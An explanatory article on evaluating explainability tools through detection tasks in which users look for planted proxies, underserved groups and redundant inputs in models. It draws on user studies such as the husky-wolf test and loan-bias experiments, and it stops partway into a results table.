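# Testing explainability tools by asking users to find proxies, bias and redundant inputs

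## Why explanations are tested by giving people questions to answer

An explainability tool is software that shows people how a machine-learning model reaches its outputs. The people who decide whether to deploy a model usually cannot follow its workings directly. They may rely on such a tool to judge whether the model is sound, so it matters whether they learn anything true from it. Researchers can test this by giving people the tool, asking them questions about the model that the researchers can already answer, and counting the correct replies.

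### A model and its explanation

Models that predict from a table are the easiest to picture. Each row is a person or a case, each column is an input such as income or debt, and the model turns a row into a score or a yes-or-no answer. A training algorithm fits the model to past rows with recorded outcomes.

People inspect the model through an explanation interface, meaning the charts, text or chat that show how it works. *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation* (Mohseni, Zarei and Ragan, 2018) distinguishes the global explanations shown there, which describe the whole model, from the local ones, which account for a single prediction. Explanations commonly include feature attribution, which gives each input a number for how much it pushed a prediction up or down. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners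 about a recent project, and about 71% reported using some form of feature attribution.

Two methods for computing attributions recur throughout this literature. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which makes many altered copies of a row, runs the model on them, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, with the copies nearest the original counting most. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which starts from the average prediction, reveals the row's inputs one at a time, and records how far the expected prediction moves at each step. The size of a step can depend on the order, so SHAP averages over all orders. The attributions add up to the difference between the row's prediction and the average.

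For a model that is itself a weighted sum, and if the inputs vary independently, SHAP comes down to one line of arithmetic: the attribution is the input's weight times the difference between this applicant's value and the average value. Take an invented lender whose model gives every applicant 40 points, adds or subtracts points for four inputs, and approves anyone who reaches 60. The average applicant scores 69. One applicant scores 54, and the interface shows why:

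| Input | Points per unit | Average applicant | This applicant | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly income (thousands) | +0.6 | 50 | 45 | −3 |
| Monthly take-home pay (thousands) | +4 | 3 | 2.75 | −1 |
| Debt (thousands) | −1 | 10 | 12 | −2 |
| Career break (months) | −0.5 | 6 | 24 | −9 |

The attributions sum to −15, which takes 69 down to 54. A loan officer can see at once that the career break caused most of the drop. This helps explain one refusal, but it doesn't establish whether the lender should be using the model.

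### Three questions for someone deciding whether to deploy

*Which inputs are proxies?* A proxy is an input that stands in for something correlated with the outcome, sometimes a protected trait such as gender, without causing the outcome itself. Suppose that career breaks don't cause defaults, but that women take more of them, and that women who borrowed from this lender in the past got worse terms and defaulted more often. The model can then give women lower scores even though the table has no gender column. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) uses loan approval as an example of a case where people may want a fair model but cannot write their whole notion of fairness into the system. Proxies need not involve a protected trait. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a medical case in which the patient's ID number correlated heavily with the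 outcome, both in the training data and in the data set aside for checking. A model that relies on the ID number looks accurate in that check but does worse on patients whose numbers don't follow the pattern.

*Which groups does the model serve poorly?* A group is underserved if the model makes more errors, or gives worse outcomes, for that group than for others. The lender's model might be right about nine in ten applicants overall but far less often about applicants under 25. If few young people apply, these errors barely change the overall figure. Whoever deploys the model will be accountable for refusing those applicants.

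*Which inputs could the lender drop?* Monthly take-home pay nearly repeats yearly income. If the lender retrains the model without it, the weight on yearly income will grow to compensate, and the predictions will be about as good as before. Monthly pay is therefore redundant, but it is not irrelevant, because it still affects the present model's output and lowered this applicant's score by a point. The lender has to collect, store and protect every input it keeps, and each one adds another way for something to go wrong.

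Someone who knew the lender's formula could still not answer any of these questions. They would need to know who has career breaks to recognise the proxy, who repaid their loans to find the underserved group, and how closely the two pay columns are correlated to judge redundancy. That correlation also breaks the independence assumption behind the arithmetic in the table. An interface that shows only attributions leaves users to find this information themselves. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani et al., 2025) describes the same gap at hand-off. Engineers deliver a ranked list of influential variables and believe they have given a transparent rationale, but decision-makers want to know why one variable outranks another and whether the data sources remain reliable under all operating conditions.

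In a detection task, researchers ask the user to find a fault of this kind, then check the answer against their record of the model's faults.

### Where detection tasks sit among other tests

Doshi-Velez and Kim sorted tests of explanations into three levels, which still influence current taxonomies, according to *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026). In application-grounded evaluation, experts use the explanation while doing their real work, such as diagnosing patients. In human-grounded evaluation, lay people do a simplified task that keeps the essence of the real one, which costs less and allows more participants. Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. The researcher computes a formal property of the explanation, such as how few inputs it mentions, and treats that as a measure of quality. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought this last kind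 most appropriate once experiments with people had validated the class of model.

Detection tasks can belong to either of the levels that involve people. A test in which a bank's risk officers audit the bank's own model would be application-grounded, while one in which online volunteers look for a proxy in an invented lender's model would be human-grounded. At the application-grounded level, Doshi-Velez and Kim would judge an explanation by end results such as better identification of errors and less discrimination, which is close to what the three questions test.

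A second scheme goes by what the researcher measures. After reviewing 226 papers, Mohseni and colleagues listed five kinds of measure:

- the user's mental model, meaning how the user understands the system
- the usefulness of the explanation and satisfaction with it
- trust and reliance
- human-AI task performance
- computational measures

Detection tasks mainly measure human-AI task performance, a category that also includes users' success at predicting when a model will fail. They also partly test the user's mental model, because finding a proxy requires some understanding of how the model uses it. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) describes satisfaction and task performance as the most common of the five kinds of measure in practice.

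With computed measures, a researcher can alter an input that the explanation ranks as important, check that the prediction changes, and repeat this for thousands of rows with almost no effort. This catches explanations that misdescribe the model, but it can't establish whether a person looking at the display would notice the fault. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) make this criticism in *Beyond Proxy Metrics* and propose an alternative in which language models that also read images replace the human participants, and the researcher uses the models' performance to rank explanation methods. They argue that the ranking can be right even when the scores are wrong, as long as the models' errors for two methods differ by less than the gap between the human averages. By that reasoning, the approach is weakest when two interfaces are nearly as good as each other. Kenny and colleagues offer it as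 a complement to user testing.

In a simulation task, a person sees an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output, and the researcher checks the prediction by running the model. The answers are easy to score and hard to dispute. But a participant could predict most of the lender's decisions from income and debt without ever thinking about the career-break column, since most applicants have had short career breaks or none. The "forbidden features" task in *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) is closer to detection. The user decides whether the model relied on a banned input, and the correct answer depends on whether that input affects the output. Detecting a proxy takes a further step, because the user has to work out that an innocent-looking input is standing in for the banned one.

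(The literature also uses the phrase "proxy task", confusingly, for two unrelated things. Doshi-Velez and Kim apply it to tests without people, while in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (2020) it means predicting the system's output. Neither has anything to do with proxy inputs.)

### How few papers test on people

In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) worked with a professional librarian to find 18,254 papers on explainable AI in the Scopus database. Only 253 had terms in the title or abstract suggesting that people took part in an evaluation. The team read those 253, excluded 16 as off topic, and found that 128 had tested anything on people, which is 0.7% of the 18,254.

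That figure is best read as a minimum. The search looked for "human", "user" or a similar word just before a word such as "evaluation", "test" or "feedback". "Study" was not on the list, so the search would have missed a paper whose abstract mentioned only a "user study", and nobody checked the roughly 18,000 papers that the filter rejected. Narrower surveys have found higher shares of papers with user evaluations. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, reviewed 312 papers that introduced an explanation method at twelve leading computer-science conferences between 2014 and 2020. One in five evaluated with users, and one in three gave only hand-picked examples. Moshkovitz and colleagues found user studies in 11% of 617 explainability papers from three large machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. They used a language model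 to read the papers, and they left out the human-computer interaction venues, where user studies are more common.

So the share at the main machine-learning conferences is probably between a tenth and a fifth, which is low for a field that aims to help people understand. Detection tasks must be even rarer, because many of the 128 papers that Suh and colleagues credited with a human evaluation had only asked participants whether they found the method explainable, or which of two explanations was more explainable when one was plainly worse.

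### Why a satisfied user may not be an informed one

Those are self-report questions, which ask users to rate their own understanding, satisfaction, confidence or trust. Asking them has a reasonable basis in the evaluation framework of DARPA, the US defence research agency, as *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019) presents it. In that framework, explanations should improve users' mental models and performance, and these in turn should produce appropriate trust. If that were the only way to produce trust, researchers could measure trust and infer that mental models and performance had improved.

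*The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability* (Herman, 2017) separates descriptive explanations, which are as faithful to the model as their format allows, from persuasive ones, which give up some of that faithfulness to suit the user's preferences, knowledge or expectations. Some persuasion is unavoidable. Nobody can take in a decision tree forty levels deep, so a designer may reasonably cut it to ten. But the user cannot see what was removed. If the lender's interface showed only yearly income and debt, loan officers would find it clear and sensible, because they expect both to matter in a loan decision. They might well rate it above the full table, even though it leaves out their only clue to the proxy.

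Conversely, Nauta and colleagues point out that users may judge a faithful explanation wrong because the model learned nonsense from flawed data, and that looking at the explanation cannot settle whether it or the model is at fault. For example, an officer might mark the interface down for showing an odd nine-point penalty for a career break, even though the officer needed to see that penalty.

Herman expected publication to make this worse, because researchers would publish and copy the methods that please evaluators, and the field would drift towards explanations that suit human taste without anyone having chosen that. Some researchers have taken this concern, which applies to human evaluation in general, as a reason to leave people out of the test. Detection tasks address part of it because the correct answer depends on the model and its data, so a display that hides the fault gets no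 credit for being persuasive.

### Measuring usefulness in a later task

In *Measure Utility, Gain Trust*, Davis, Glenski and colleagues (2020) turned this reasoning into a proposal to grade how well users do a "downstream task" with an explanation's help. They trace the practice of measuring trust to the years when developers understood their own systems and wanted a sceptical public to accept them. They argue that this goal stopped making sense once neural networks became opaque even to the people who built them, and that designing explanations to raise trust scores became a kind of "metric hacking". Researchers can't simply grade the explanation itself either, because in most cases there is no correct explanation to compare it with.

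Davis and colleagues recommend a controlled experiment in which all participants do the same task and see the model's outputs, but a randomly chosen group does not see the explanation. The difference in performance between the groups is the evidence of usefulness. Where it makes sense, they would also like to measure how people do without the model and how the model does without people, since an explanation may help people who still do worse than the model alone. They count the claim of usefulness as falsified when the groups do not differ significantly. This is too strict a test, because a small study can easily miss a real benefit, but it does allow a study to count against the tool.

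Several of the proposed tasks are detection tasks, though they aren't called that. In one, users try to discover that an image classifier recognises trains by the rails or boats by the water. In another, users see a model's wrong decisions and say whether incorrect data, biased data or bad inference caused them. The loan version of that task depends on what an applicant would have to change to get a better answer. Paying down existing credit is a reasonable demand, but having to change gender or race is a sign of bias.

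Davis and colleagues suggested these experiments but ran none of them. Each experiment depends on someone knowing the right answer beforehand. They proposed having researchers label the causes of a model's mistakes and check that the labels agree. They would find out whether more training data helps by retraining the model. The faults of a model already in use are rarely all known, so researchers often build faults into a model deliberately.

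## Preparing a model with known faults

Researchers need to know which faults a model has so that they can check users' answers. They usually choose a fault, alter the training data so that a model will learn it, and train the model. They then verify that the model has the fault, since altering the data doesn't guarantee it. They also need a model without the fault, to see whether users report it when it isn't there.

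### Planting the fault

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted faults in image classifiers before asking anyone to judge them. One model sorted X-rays of children's hands into five stages of development. The team added a hospital tag, which has no bearing on a child's age, to the pre-puberty images in the training set, and the model trained on that set came to rely on the tag. They call such an input a spurious signal, meaning one that predicts the outcome in the data but has no meaningful connection to how the outcome arises. They also used a striped pattern and a blurred background as spurious signals. Each signal covers a known part of the image, so the team knew in advance what a faithful explanation should highlight.

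Researchers can plant a proxy in a table of loan applicants by filling in a column so that it follows the outcome. They can create an underserved group by deleting or mislabelling some of its records, and a redundant input by copying a column. The fault should be one that people would recognise once they saw it but would not find without the tool. *Two4Two* (2021) presents a program for generating images with biases that are meant to matter to the model's predictions but be hard for people to notice by looking through the training data.

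Researchers can also alter the model's output instead of the data. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, trained eight models on the records of stroke patients and made three faulty copies of each by adding a rule that changed its output. One kind of rule lowered the predicted risk for patients with a certain combination of traits, so that a 50% risk became 27%. Others reversed the effect of an established risk factor, or inserted a sudden jump in risk at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or delay before treatment. A program chose the details of each rule at random, so the researchers could not favour faults that were easy to find.

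This method sets the size of the fault exactly, but the fault has no origin in the training records, so a user who searched them for the cause would find nothing. That would matter in a test of an interface that also shows people the training data, but it did not matter in Liu and Yang's test because their auditor, the language model GPT-6 Astra, had access only to the predictions.

### Verifying that the model has it

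A model may not learn a fault that researchers plant in its training data. If income and debt already predict repayment well, the training algorithm may give little weight to the column that the researchers altered. Liu and Yang nearly had a similar problem when their program chose to reverse a risk factor that had almost no effect in the sound model. Reversing it would have changed almost nothing, and an auditor who correctly reported no fault would have been marked wrong. Before testing began, they set a minimum effect and redrew the fault.

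For spurious signals, Adebayo and colleagues check this with a spurious score. They start with inputs that lack the signal and that the model does not already assign to the target class, meaning the class that the signal went with in training. They add the signal to each one and run the model again:

spurious score = inputs that switch to the target class ÷ inputs tested

For the hand X-rays, this is the share of images from other predicted stages that the model relabels as pre-puberty when the tag is added. Images it already labels pre-puberty must be excluded, because they would probably keep that label when tagged and inflate the score.

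The team treated a model as faulty if it scored above 0.85, and as sound if it scored below 0.1 for every class and all three signals. Models in between counted as neither. The wide gap makes it hard to dispute which models are faulty, but it also restricts the test to faults that dominate the model. A network that relabelled 40% of X-rays because of a tag would be a serious problem in a hospital, but these cut-offs would exclude it. Smaller faults are probably harder to find. The only fault that GPT-6 Astra missed in Liu and Yang's test was the smallest of the eight reversals, though one miss by one auditor is weak evidence.

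Researchers can use the same score to identify the sound model, but only for the signals they thought to test. Models trained on real data contain irregularities that nobody planted. GPT-6 Astra reported at least one problem in 21 of its 24 audits of the clean stroke models. In six of them, the first problem it listed was present in the model and large enough to pass a check that Liu and Yang had set in advance. So researchers who record only what they planted will sometimes mark a real problem as a false alarm.

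To prevent this, they can run the same checks on the inputs they left alone. Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024) did something similar in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*. After adding a university column as a proxy for gender, they measured how closely every column shown to participants tracked gender. On a scale from 0 to 1, university scored at least 0.417, and no other categorical column scored above 0.082. A participant who named occupation as a gender proxy would therefore have been wrong about these data, even if the answer sounded plausible.

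Two networks trained on the same data can differ slightly by chance, so Adebayo and colleagues trained five models for each condition and averaged the results. It also helps to decide which answers count as correct before anyone takes the test, as Liu and Yang did, since researchers who have seen the responses may be tempted to change the criteria. In their final review, Liu and Yang found that error messages from the auditor's query tool exposed the code that added the planted fault, and they fixed this before the first run.

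### An invented loan model

In this invented example, researchers generate a lender's records of past borrowers, with columns for income, debt, age, postcode, years of schooling and highest qualification. Most people from wealthy families live in a district called Hillside, and they repay more often because relatives help them when money is short. Living in Hillside does not itself help anyone repay. The table has no column for family wealth, so a model can pick up its effect only through the postcode.

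The researchers also delete many of the loans that borrowers under 25 repaid, which makes young people look riskier than they are. They fill in years of schooling so that it nearly repeats highest qualification. Then they train the faulty model. For the sound model, they shuffle the postcodes among borrowers and restore the deleted loans. They leave the education columns as they are, so these overlap in both models. After checking the faulty model, they write this answer key:

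| Question | Check | Result | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which input is a proxy? | Change the postcode of refused applicants to Hillside | 352 of 400 become approvals | Postcode |
| Which group does the model serve poorly? | Count refusals among applicants who would have repaid | 27% under 25, 12% of the rest | Applicants under 25 |
| Which input could the lender drop? | Retrain without it | Accuracy goes from 0.842 to 0.841 | Years of schooling |

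The postcode check is a spurious score with approval as the target class. The researchers take 400 refused applicants from outside Hillside and change only the postcode. In the faulty model, this turns 352 of the refusals into approvals, a score of 0.88, which is just above Adebayo and colleagues' cut-off for a faulty model. In the sound model, it turns 24 into approvals, a score of 0.06, which is below the 0.1 cut-off for a sound model. Those 24 applicants were so close to approval that the tiny weight the model had put on postcode by chance was enough to change the decision.

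Comparing the two models also guards against guessing. Postcode is a well-known proxy, so a participant might name it without opening the interface. That answer would be correct for the faulty model but wrong for the sound one, so a participant who sees both can't get full marks from general knowledge alone.

The researchers generated the repayment outcomes, so they know which refused applicants would have repaid and can count the wrongful refusals. A real lender would have to estimate that number, because it has no repayment records for the people it turned away.

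Redundancy needs a different check, because a redundant input still affects the existing model's decisions. The researchers retrain the model without the input for years of schooling and test it on 2,000 unseen applicants. The retrained model makes two more mistakes than the original, a difference that could come from chance in training.

With both education columns removed, accuracy falls to 0.79, which is 104 more mistakes than with every input. The lender can therefore drop one of the columns but not both. A participant might reasonably suggest dropping highest qualification and keeping years of schooling. Before marking that answer wrong, the researchers would have to retrain the model without highest qualification and see whether it does as well.

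### Where the faults come from

The invented lender's data are wholly synthetic, and its researchers know what causes repayment because they wrote the rule. Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, used 10,000 synthetic job candidates for the same reason, with disparities of known direction and size between groups. Knowing the rule doesn't show researchers which parts of the data the model uses, so *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?* also uses its image generator to measure how relevant each biased attribute is to the model. The study scored its 240 participants against that ground truth.

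Synthetic data omit anything about real borrowers that the researchers didn't think to include. This is a particular problem when the participants are experts. An experienced loan officer knows that people in certain occupations have irregular incomes, and would look for signs of this in the table. If the researchers assigned occupations at random, that knowledge would be useless or even misleading, and the test would underrate what the officer could do with the interface at work.

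Adding columns to real records avoids some of this. Goyal and colleagues started with about 14,000 loans from Prosper, a lending website, and added each applicant's gender and university. They trained a model on this data instead of using mock-up explanations, because they worried that artificial explanations would affect how participants judged the model. But each recorded outcome belongs to the original borrower, while the added columns follow a pattern in which women repay less often. The team therefore had to estimate how likely each edited applicant was to repay before measuring how accurate anyone's decisions were.

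Researchers can also degrade the training data and identify the faults that result. For *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026), Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues trained a model of hourly bicycle rentals on a random part of the available records, which raised its average error from about 80 rentals to about 130. Their answer key consists of the ranges of each input where this model differs most from one trained on all the records. These faults resemble those of a real model with too little data, and the researchers did not have to design them. The key is less certain, however, because the better model is also wrong by about 80 rentals on average, and its errors may account for part of the gap between the two models in some ranges.

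Faults found in real models are the most realistic. Adebayo and colleagues cite a network for detecting hip fractures that relied on the type of scanner. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) recounts how Amazon's résumé screener marked down graduates of all-women's colleges after learning from ten years of mostly male hiring. But a real model may also have undiscovered faults, so if a participant reports a different fault, the researchers may not know whether it is real or a false alarm. Participants may also have read about the famous cases.

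Planting a fault lets researchers know what users should find, but it usually makes the test less realistic. The results are still useful, though a failure is more informative than a success. If people can't find a large, clean planted fault with a tool's help, they are unlikely to find a smaller one in messy data, unless they know the field well enough to spot it. People who find the planted fault might still miss one in a model that a bank or hospital actually uses.

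### Judgements that computation cannot make

The spurious score measures how much a model relies on an input, but heavy reliance is not always a fault. If the researchers gave the refused applicants a much higher income, the invented model would approve many of them, which would be reasonable. The postcode is different because living in Hillside doesn't cause people to repay, which the researchers know only because they set it up that way.

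With real records, researchers would see that people in Hillside repay more often and would have to explain why. Family wealth might account for both the address and the repayment, or the district might have better-paid jobs, so that living there really does help. *Outcome-Explorer* (Hoque and Mueller, 2021) describes why software cannot always decide between such explanations. Algorithms that search for causal structure test which columns are still related when others are held fixed, and several structures can pass all the tests. Someone who knows the subject then has to choose. Adebayo and colleagues make a similar point about images, where calling a signal spurious ultimately takes domain expertise. On real data, labeling a column a "proxy" in the answer key is partly an expert opinion, so researchers should check that several experts share it before marking anyone wrong.

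Deciding which group is underserved requires a choice of fairness measure. Suppose that half of the 2,000 test applicants are under 25, and that the faulty model treats them as follows:

| | Under 25 | 25 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who would repay | 700 | 600 |
| Refused among these | 189 (27%) | 72 (12%) |
| Applicants who would default | 300 | 400 |
| Approved among these | 36 | 19 |
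| Approved in total | 547 | 547 |

The model wrongly refuses young applicants at a much higher rate than the other group, but it satisfies demographic parity because it approves both groups at the same rate. Goyal and colleagues chose demographic parity for their study, partly because earlier research had found that lay people understand it more easily than other measures. They also cite a rule from US anti-discrimination law that treats an approval rate below four-fifths of the other group's as evidence of adverse impact. The invented lender would pass because its ratio is exactly 1, even though it turns away more than a quarter of the young people who would have repaid.

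The disagreement can be just as large with real data. *I think this is fair* (2025) describes a single credit model for which the difference between groups ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the measure and the feature that defined the groups. The test set held only 200 people, so very small groups may explain some of the extremes. Verheyden and colleagues count more than fifty proposed measures, many of them incompatible with one another, and regard choosing among them as a value judgement. Their interface let users weight four measures. The weights could change which group came out worst, so the team had to log each user's settings to score the answer.

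Naming the measure in the question will be simpler for most studies. Researchers can check the answer to "Which group does the model wrongly refuse most often?", but they can't check the answer to "Which group does the model treat unfairly?" until someone chooses a measure of unfairness. However, the narrower question doesn't test whether users would have thought to look at wrongful refusals themselves.

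## Asking users to find proxies

Researchers with an answer key can ask users to name the suspicious input, say whether the model should be deployed, or say what the model relies on. A user can get one of these right and another wrong, so studies that ask different questions are hard to compare.

### What each question can establish

Suppose a loan officer is trying out the invented lender's faulty model, in which postcode stands in for family wealth. If the researchers ask which input is a proxy, they can mark "postcode" as correct without having to interpret the answer. But the officer learns from the question that there is a proxy to find, which nobody at a real lender would know beforehand. By asking it, the researchers also assume that a single input is at fault.

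*On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (Sonna and Grastien, 2025) gives an example from German loan records where that assumption fails. No woman in these records is both single and borrowing for a car, so the two facts together identify an applicant as a man, though neither does alone. The model rates one such man a good risk, and the explanation lists a few facts, including these two, that are enough to guarantee the decision. The list doesn't mention gender, but all the applicants in the records who fit it are men. An officer who had to name one column as the proxy could not give a complete answer. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) mentions browsing history as another source that can reveal gender through a combination of details.

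Asking users whether they would deploy the model doesn't hint that it uses a proxy, and deployment is the decision the tool is supposed to inform. But users can approve or reject a model for many reasons. The officer might reject it because 84% accuracy seems low, or notice the postcode and approve it anyway. Researchers can ask for reasons, but then someone has to read and grade them.

Users can show what they think the model relies on by describing it in their own words, choosing from a list, or predicting the model's output in cases where the suspected input suggests one output and all the other inputs suggest another. These methods test whether users understand the model, but not whether they see a fault, since a loan officer could correctly report that the model uses postcode and regard that as normal lending practice.

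### Huskies and wolves

In what became the classic test, Ribeiro and colleagues asked about both trust and reliance. They trained an image classifier on 20 photos, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 more photos, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of what the animal looked like.

The participants were 27 graduate students who had each taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They saw ten of the classifier's predictions. Eight were right, and the two mistakes were a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the model to work in the real world, why, and how they thought it told wolves from huskies. Then they saw the same ten photos with LIME explanations, which showed the parts of each photo behind the prediction, and answered again. Three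 evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had mentioned snow or the background.

| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the model | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The counts also show that trust and detection are only loosely connected. Before the explanations, 17 students did not trust the model but only 12 had mentioned snow, so at least five distrusted it for some other reason. Afterwards, only two did not mention snow, so at least one of the three who still trusted the model knew it was using snow.

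The test's weakness is that it had no separate control group. Every student saw the photos without explanations and then with them. In the second round they were studying the two telling mistakes for the second time, and being asked the same questions again hinted that their first answers had missed something. Nearly half had found the snow without explanations, and some of the others might have found it on a second look. The jump from 12 to 25 is probably too large to be due only to repetition, but the experiment can't separate the effect of repetition from that of the explanations.

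Ribeiro and colleagues also asked a comparative version of the deployment question. Crowdworkers saw explanations from two text classifiers side by side and chose the one they thought would work better in the real world. The worse classifier scored higher in the usual accuracy check, 94.0% against 88.6%, because it had learned from giveaways such as author names. On new web pages it scored 57.3%, against 69.0% for the other. Most participants chose correctly. This is easier than judging one model alone, because the contrast draws attention to the odd words. An organisation considering a single model has no cleaned-up version to compare it with.

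### The same test with control groups

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) reran the husky and wolf test with 242 people, split into eight groups that each saw one kind of display. Six groups saw heatmaps, which colour the parts of a photo that mattered to the prediction, with a different attribution method for each group. The seventh group saw only the photos and predictions. The eighth saw a placebo explanation, which looks real but carries no information about the model. The placebo was a map of the parts of the photo that stand out to the eye.

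In each of three rounds, participants studied five photos with the model's predictions, then predicted its answers for seven new photos with no explanation on screen. The model misclassified about half of the photos, so someone who only recognised the animals would score about 50%. To do much better, a participant had to work out that the background determined the model's answer.

| Display during study | Correct predictions in the last round |
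|---|---|
| Photos and predictions only | 62.9% |
| Placebo explanation | 61.4% |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1% |
| Occlusion | 78.1% |
| SmoothGrad | 78.0% |
| Other three heatmap methods | 67.9% to 73.3% |

Over the three rounds, only Grad-CAM, Occlusion and SmoothGrad did significantly better than no explanation. So the 2016 finding holds with proper controls, but only for some methods. Colin and colleagues also conclude from the placebo group that a wrong explanation is worse than none. The evidence for that is weak, because the gap in this experiment is small, and in a second experiment, on identifying leaves, the placebo group did slightly better than the group with no explanation.

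In a third experiment, on telling kit foxes from red foxes, none of the heatmaps helped. Colin and colleagues suspect that this is because a heatmap shows which parts of an image influenced the model, but not which features of those parts mattered. If the ears are highlighted on both foxes, the user still doesn't know whether their shape, size or colour matters. Across the three experiments, heatmaps helped less the more alike the highlighted regions looked. A model's reliance on snow is unusually easy to find with a heatmap, because highlighting the snow is enough to identify it.

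Participants in *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?* had to say directly which attributes of an image the model relied on. Those who saw only a range of images with the model's predictions did better than those who saw concept-based explanations. They did about as well as those who saw counterfactual explanations, which are altered images showing what would change the prediction, although the counterfactuals did help people identify some attributes more accurately. Because plain examples can work as well as explanations or better, it is even more important to include a control group.

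### Rating a model without knowing what is wrong with it

Adebayo and colleagues wanted to know whether explanations help people who don't know what fault to look for. They recruited 200 participants to assess a dog-breed classifier. Some saw a sound model, and others saw a model that relied on one of the planted signals. The paper presents the results as evidence about practitioners, but only 51 of the 200 were machine-learning researchers or practitioners, and 99 had little or no familiarity with the subject.

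The team told a randomly chosen group explicitly that the model might rely on spurious signals, and gave the others no such warning. Participants saw one of four displays:

- SmoothGrad, a heatmap averaged over many slightly altered copies of the image to remove speckle
- TCAV, which scores how strongly a class depends on a concept that someone has chosen to test, such as floppy ears
- the training images with the most influence on a prediction
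- the predictions alone, as a control

They then rated how likely they were to recommend the model for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and gave a reason. These are the median ratings:

| Display | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
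| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

If an explanation is helpful, people should rate the sound model high and the faulty model low. Only the group that had been warned and saw TCAV scores gave the faulty model a median rating below the midpoint. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations worked for people who hadn't been warned, and that only TCAV worked for those who had.

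The ratings give slightly more support for explanations. Without a warning, people who saw only predictions gave the faulty model a 4, while people with any of the three explanations gave it a 3, and the paper marks these differences as statistically significant. People with SmoothGrad or TCAV also rated the faulty model a point below the sound one. Still, a 3 would not stop anyone from deploying the model. The group with influential training images gave a 3 to everything, which looks like general caution. The ratings also don't establish that anyone who marked the faulty model down had seen the planted signal.

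The team's computed measures help explain why warned participants got so little from SmoothGrad. For dog photos with a tag added, the team compared each heatmap with an ideal one that highlighted only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical. SmoothGrad scored 0.76 for the faulty model and 0.73 for the sound one, so a user who saw the tag highlighted could hardly have told whether the model relied on it. With a blurred background, the faulty model's score was only 0.30, so the heatmap barely showed the fault.

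TCAV has a different limitation, because it can test only concepts that someone has already thought of. Adebayo and colleagues found that scores for ordinary concepts did not reveal that a model relied on an untested signal. Likewise, influential training images reveal the signal only if the user starts from an image that contains it and notices that the top-ranked images contain it too. These tools are better suited to checking for a signal the user already suspects than to finding one they don't.

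### Information that people may not be able to see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations can contain evidence of an unknown fault even if users miss it. They trained 100 faulty and 100 sound models for each of three planted signals, using pictures of simple shapes. Then they trained a separate classifier to predict from an explanation whether a faulty or a sound model had produced it. They used explanations from 70 models of each kind for training and from the other 30 for testing. The score is the share of test explanations the classifier got right, so guessing would score about 0.5.

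Every type of explanation they tested scored above that, from 0.57 to 1.00. On one set of images, heatmaps revealed the fault at least 98% of the time, even when the image lacked the signal and belonged to an unrelated class. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in those heatmaps that a person could have used.

They did not test any people, however. They trained a new classifier for each planted signal, using labelled explanations from 140 models, so the signal was unknown to the classifier only in a weak sense. A loan officer has usually seen explanations from one model and has no labels. The result does rule out the possibility that people failed because the explanations contained no useful information. It does not contradict the finding that people could not use the explanations, but it suggests that a better display, or software that interprets the explanations for users, might help them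 find some of what they miss.

### A proxy that takes two steps to recognise

Proxies in tables are usually ordinary columns, so they don't look out of place the way a hospital tag does once someone notices it. Goyal and colleagues tested how much this matters by putting the same bias into a loan model through either gender or university. The universities included several women's colleges, and the model counted attending one against the applicant. The researchers recruited 369 people in the United States through the crowdsourcing site Prolific and kept the 350 who passed the attention checks.

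Three of the six groups saw a bar chart of how much each input pushed the prediction towards "on time" or "late", and the other three saw no explanation. Within each set of three, one group's applicant data had a gender column, and the other two groups' data had a university column. The groups without explanations had 45 to 51 people each, and those with explanations had 68 or 69.

Each participant first judged ten applicants after seeing the model's predictions. The model predicted that two of the five women and three of the five men would repay on time, so its approval rate for women was two-thirds of its rate for men. Nobody mentioned fairness until after this round, when participants rated how much they agreed that the model was fair across genders.

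All groups then learned that the model had failed the four-fifths rule. One university group in each set also saw a chart of how strongly each university was associated with women or men. The other learned only that a model can discriminate through inputs other than gender, with postcodes and race as the example. After these disclosures, everyone judged ten more applicants and rated the model again.

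In the results below, parity is the participants' approval rate for women divided by their approval rate for men, and "n.s." means not statistically significant.

| Comparison | Biased input | Change in fairness rating | Change in parity |
|---|---|---|---|
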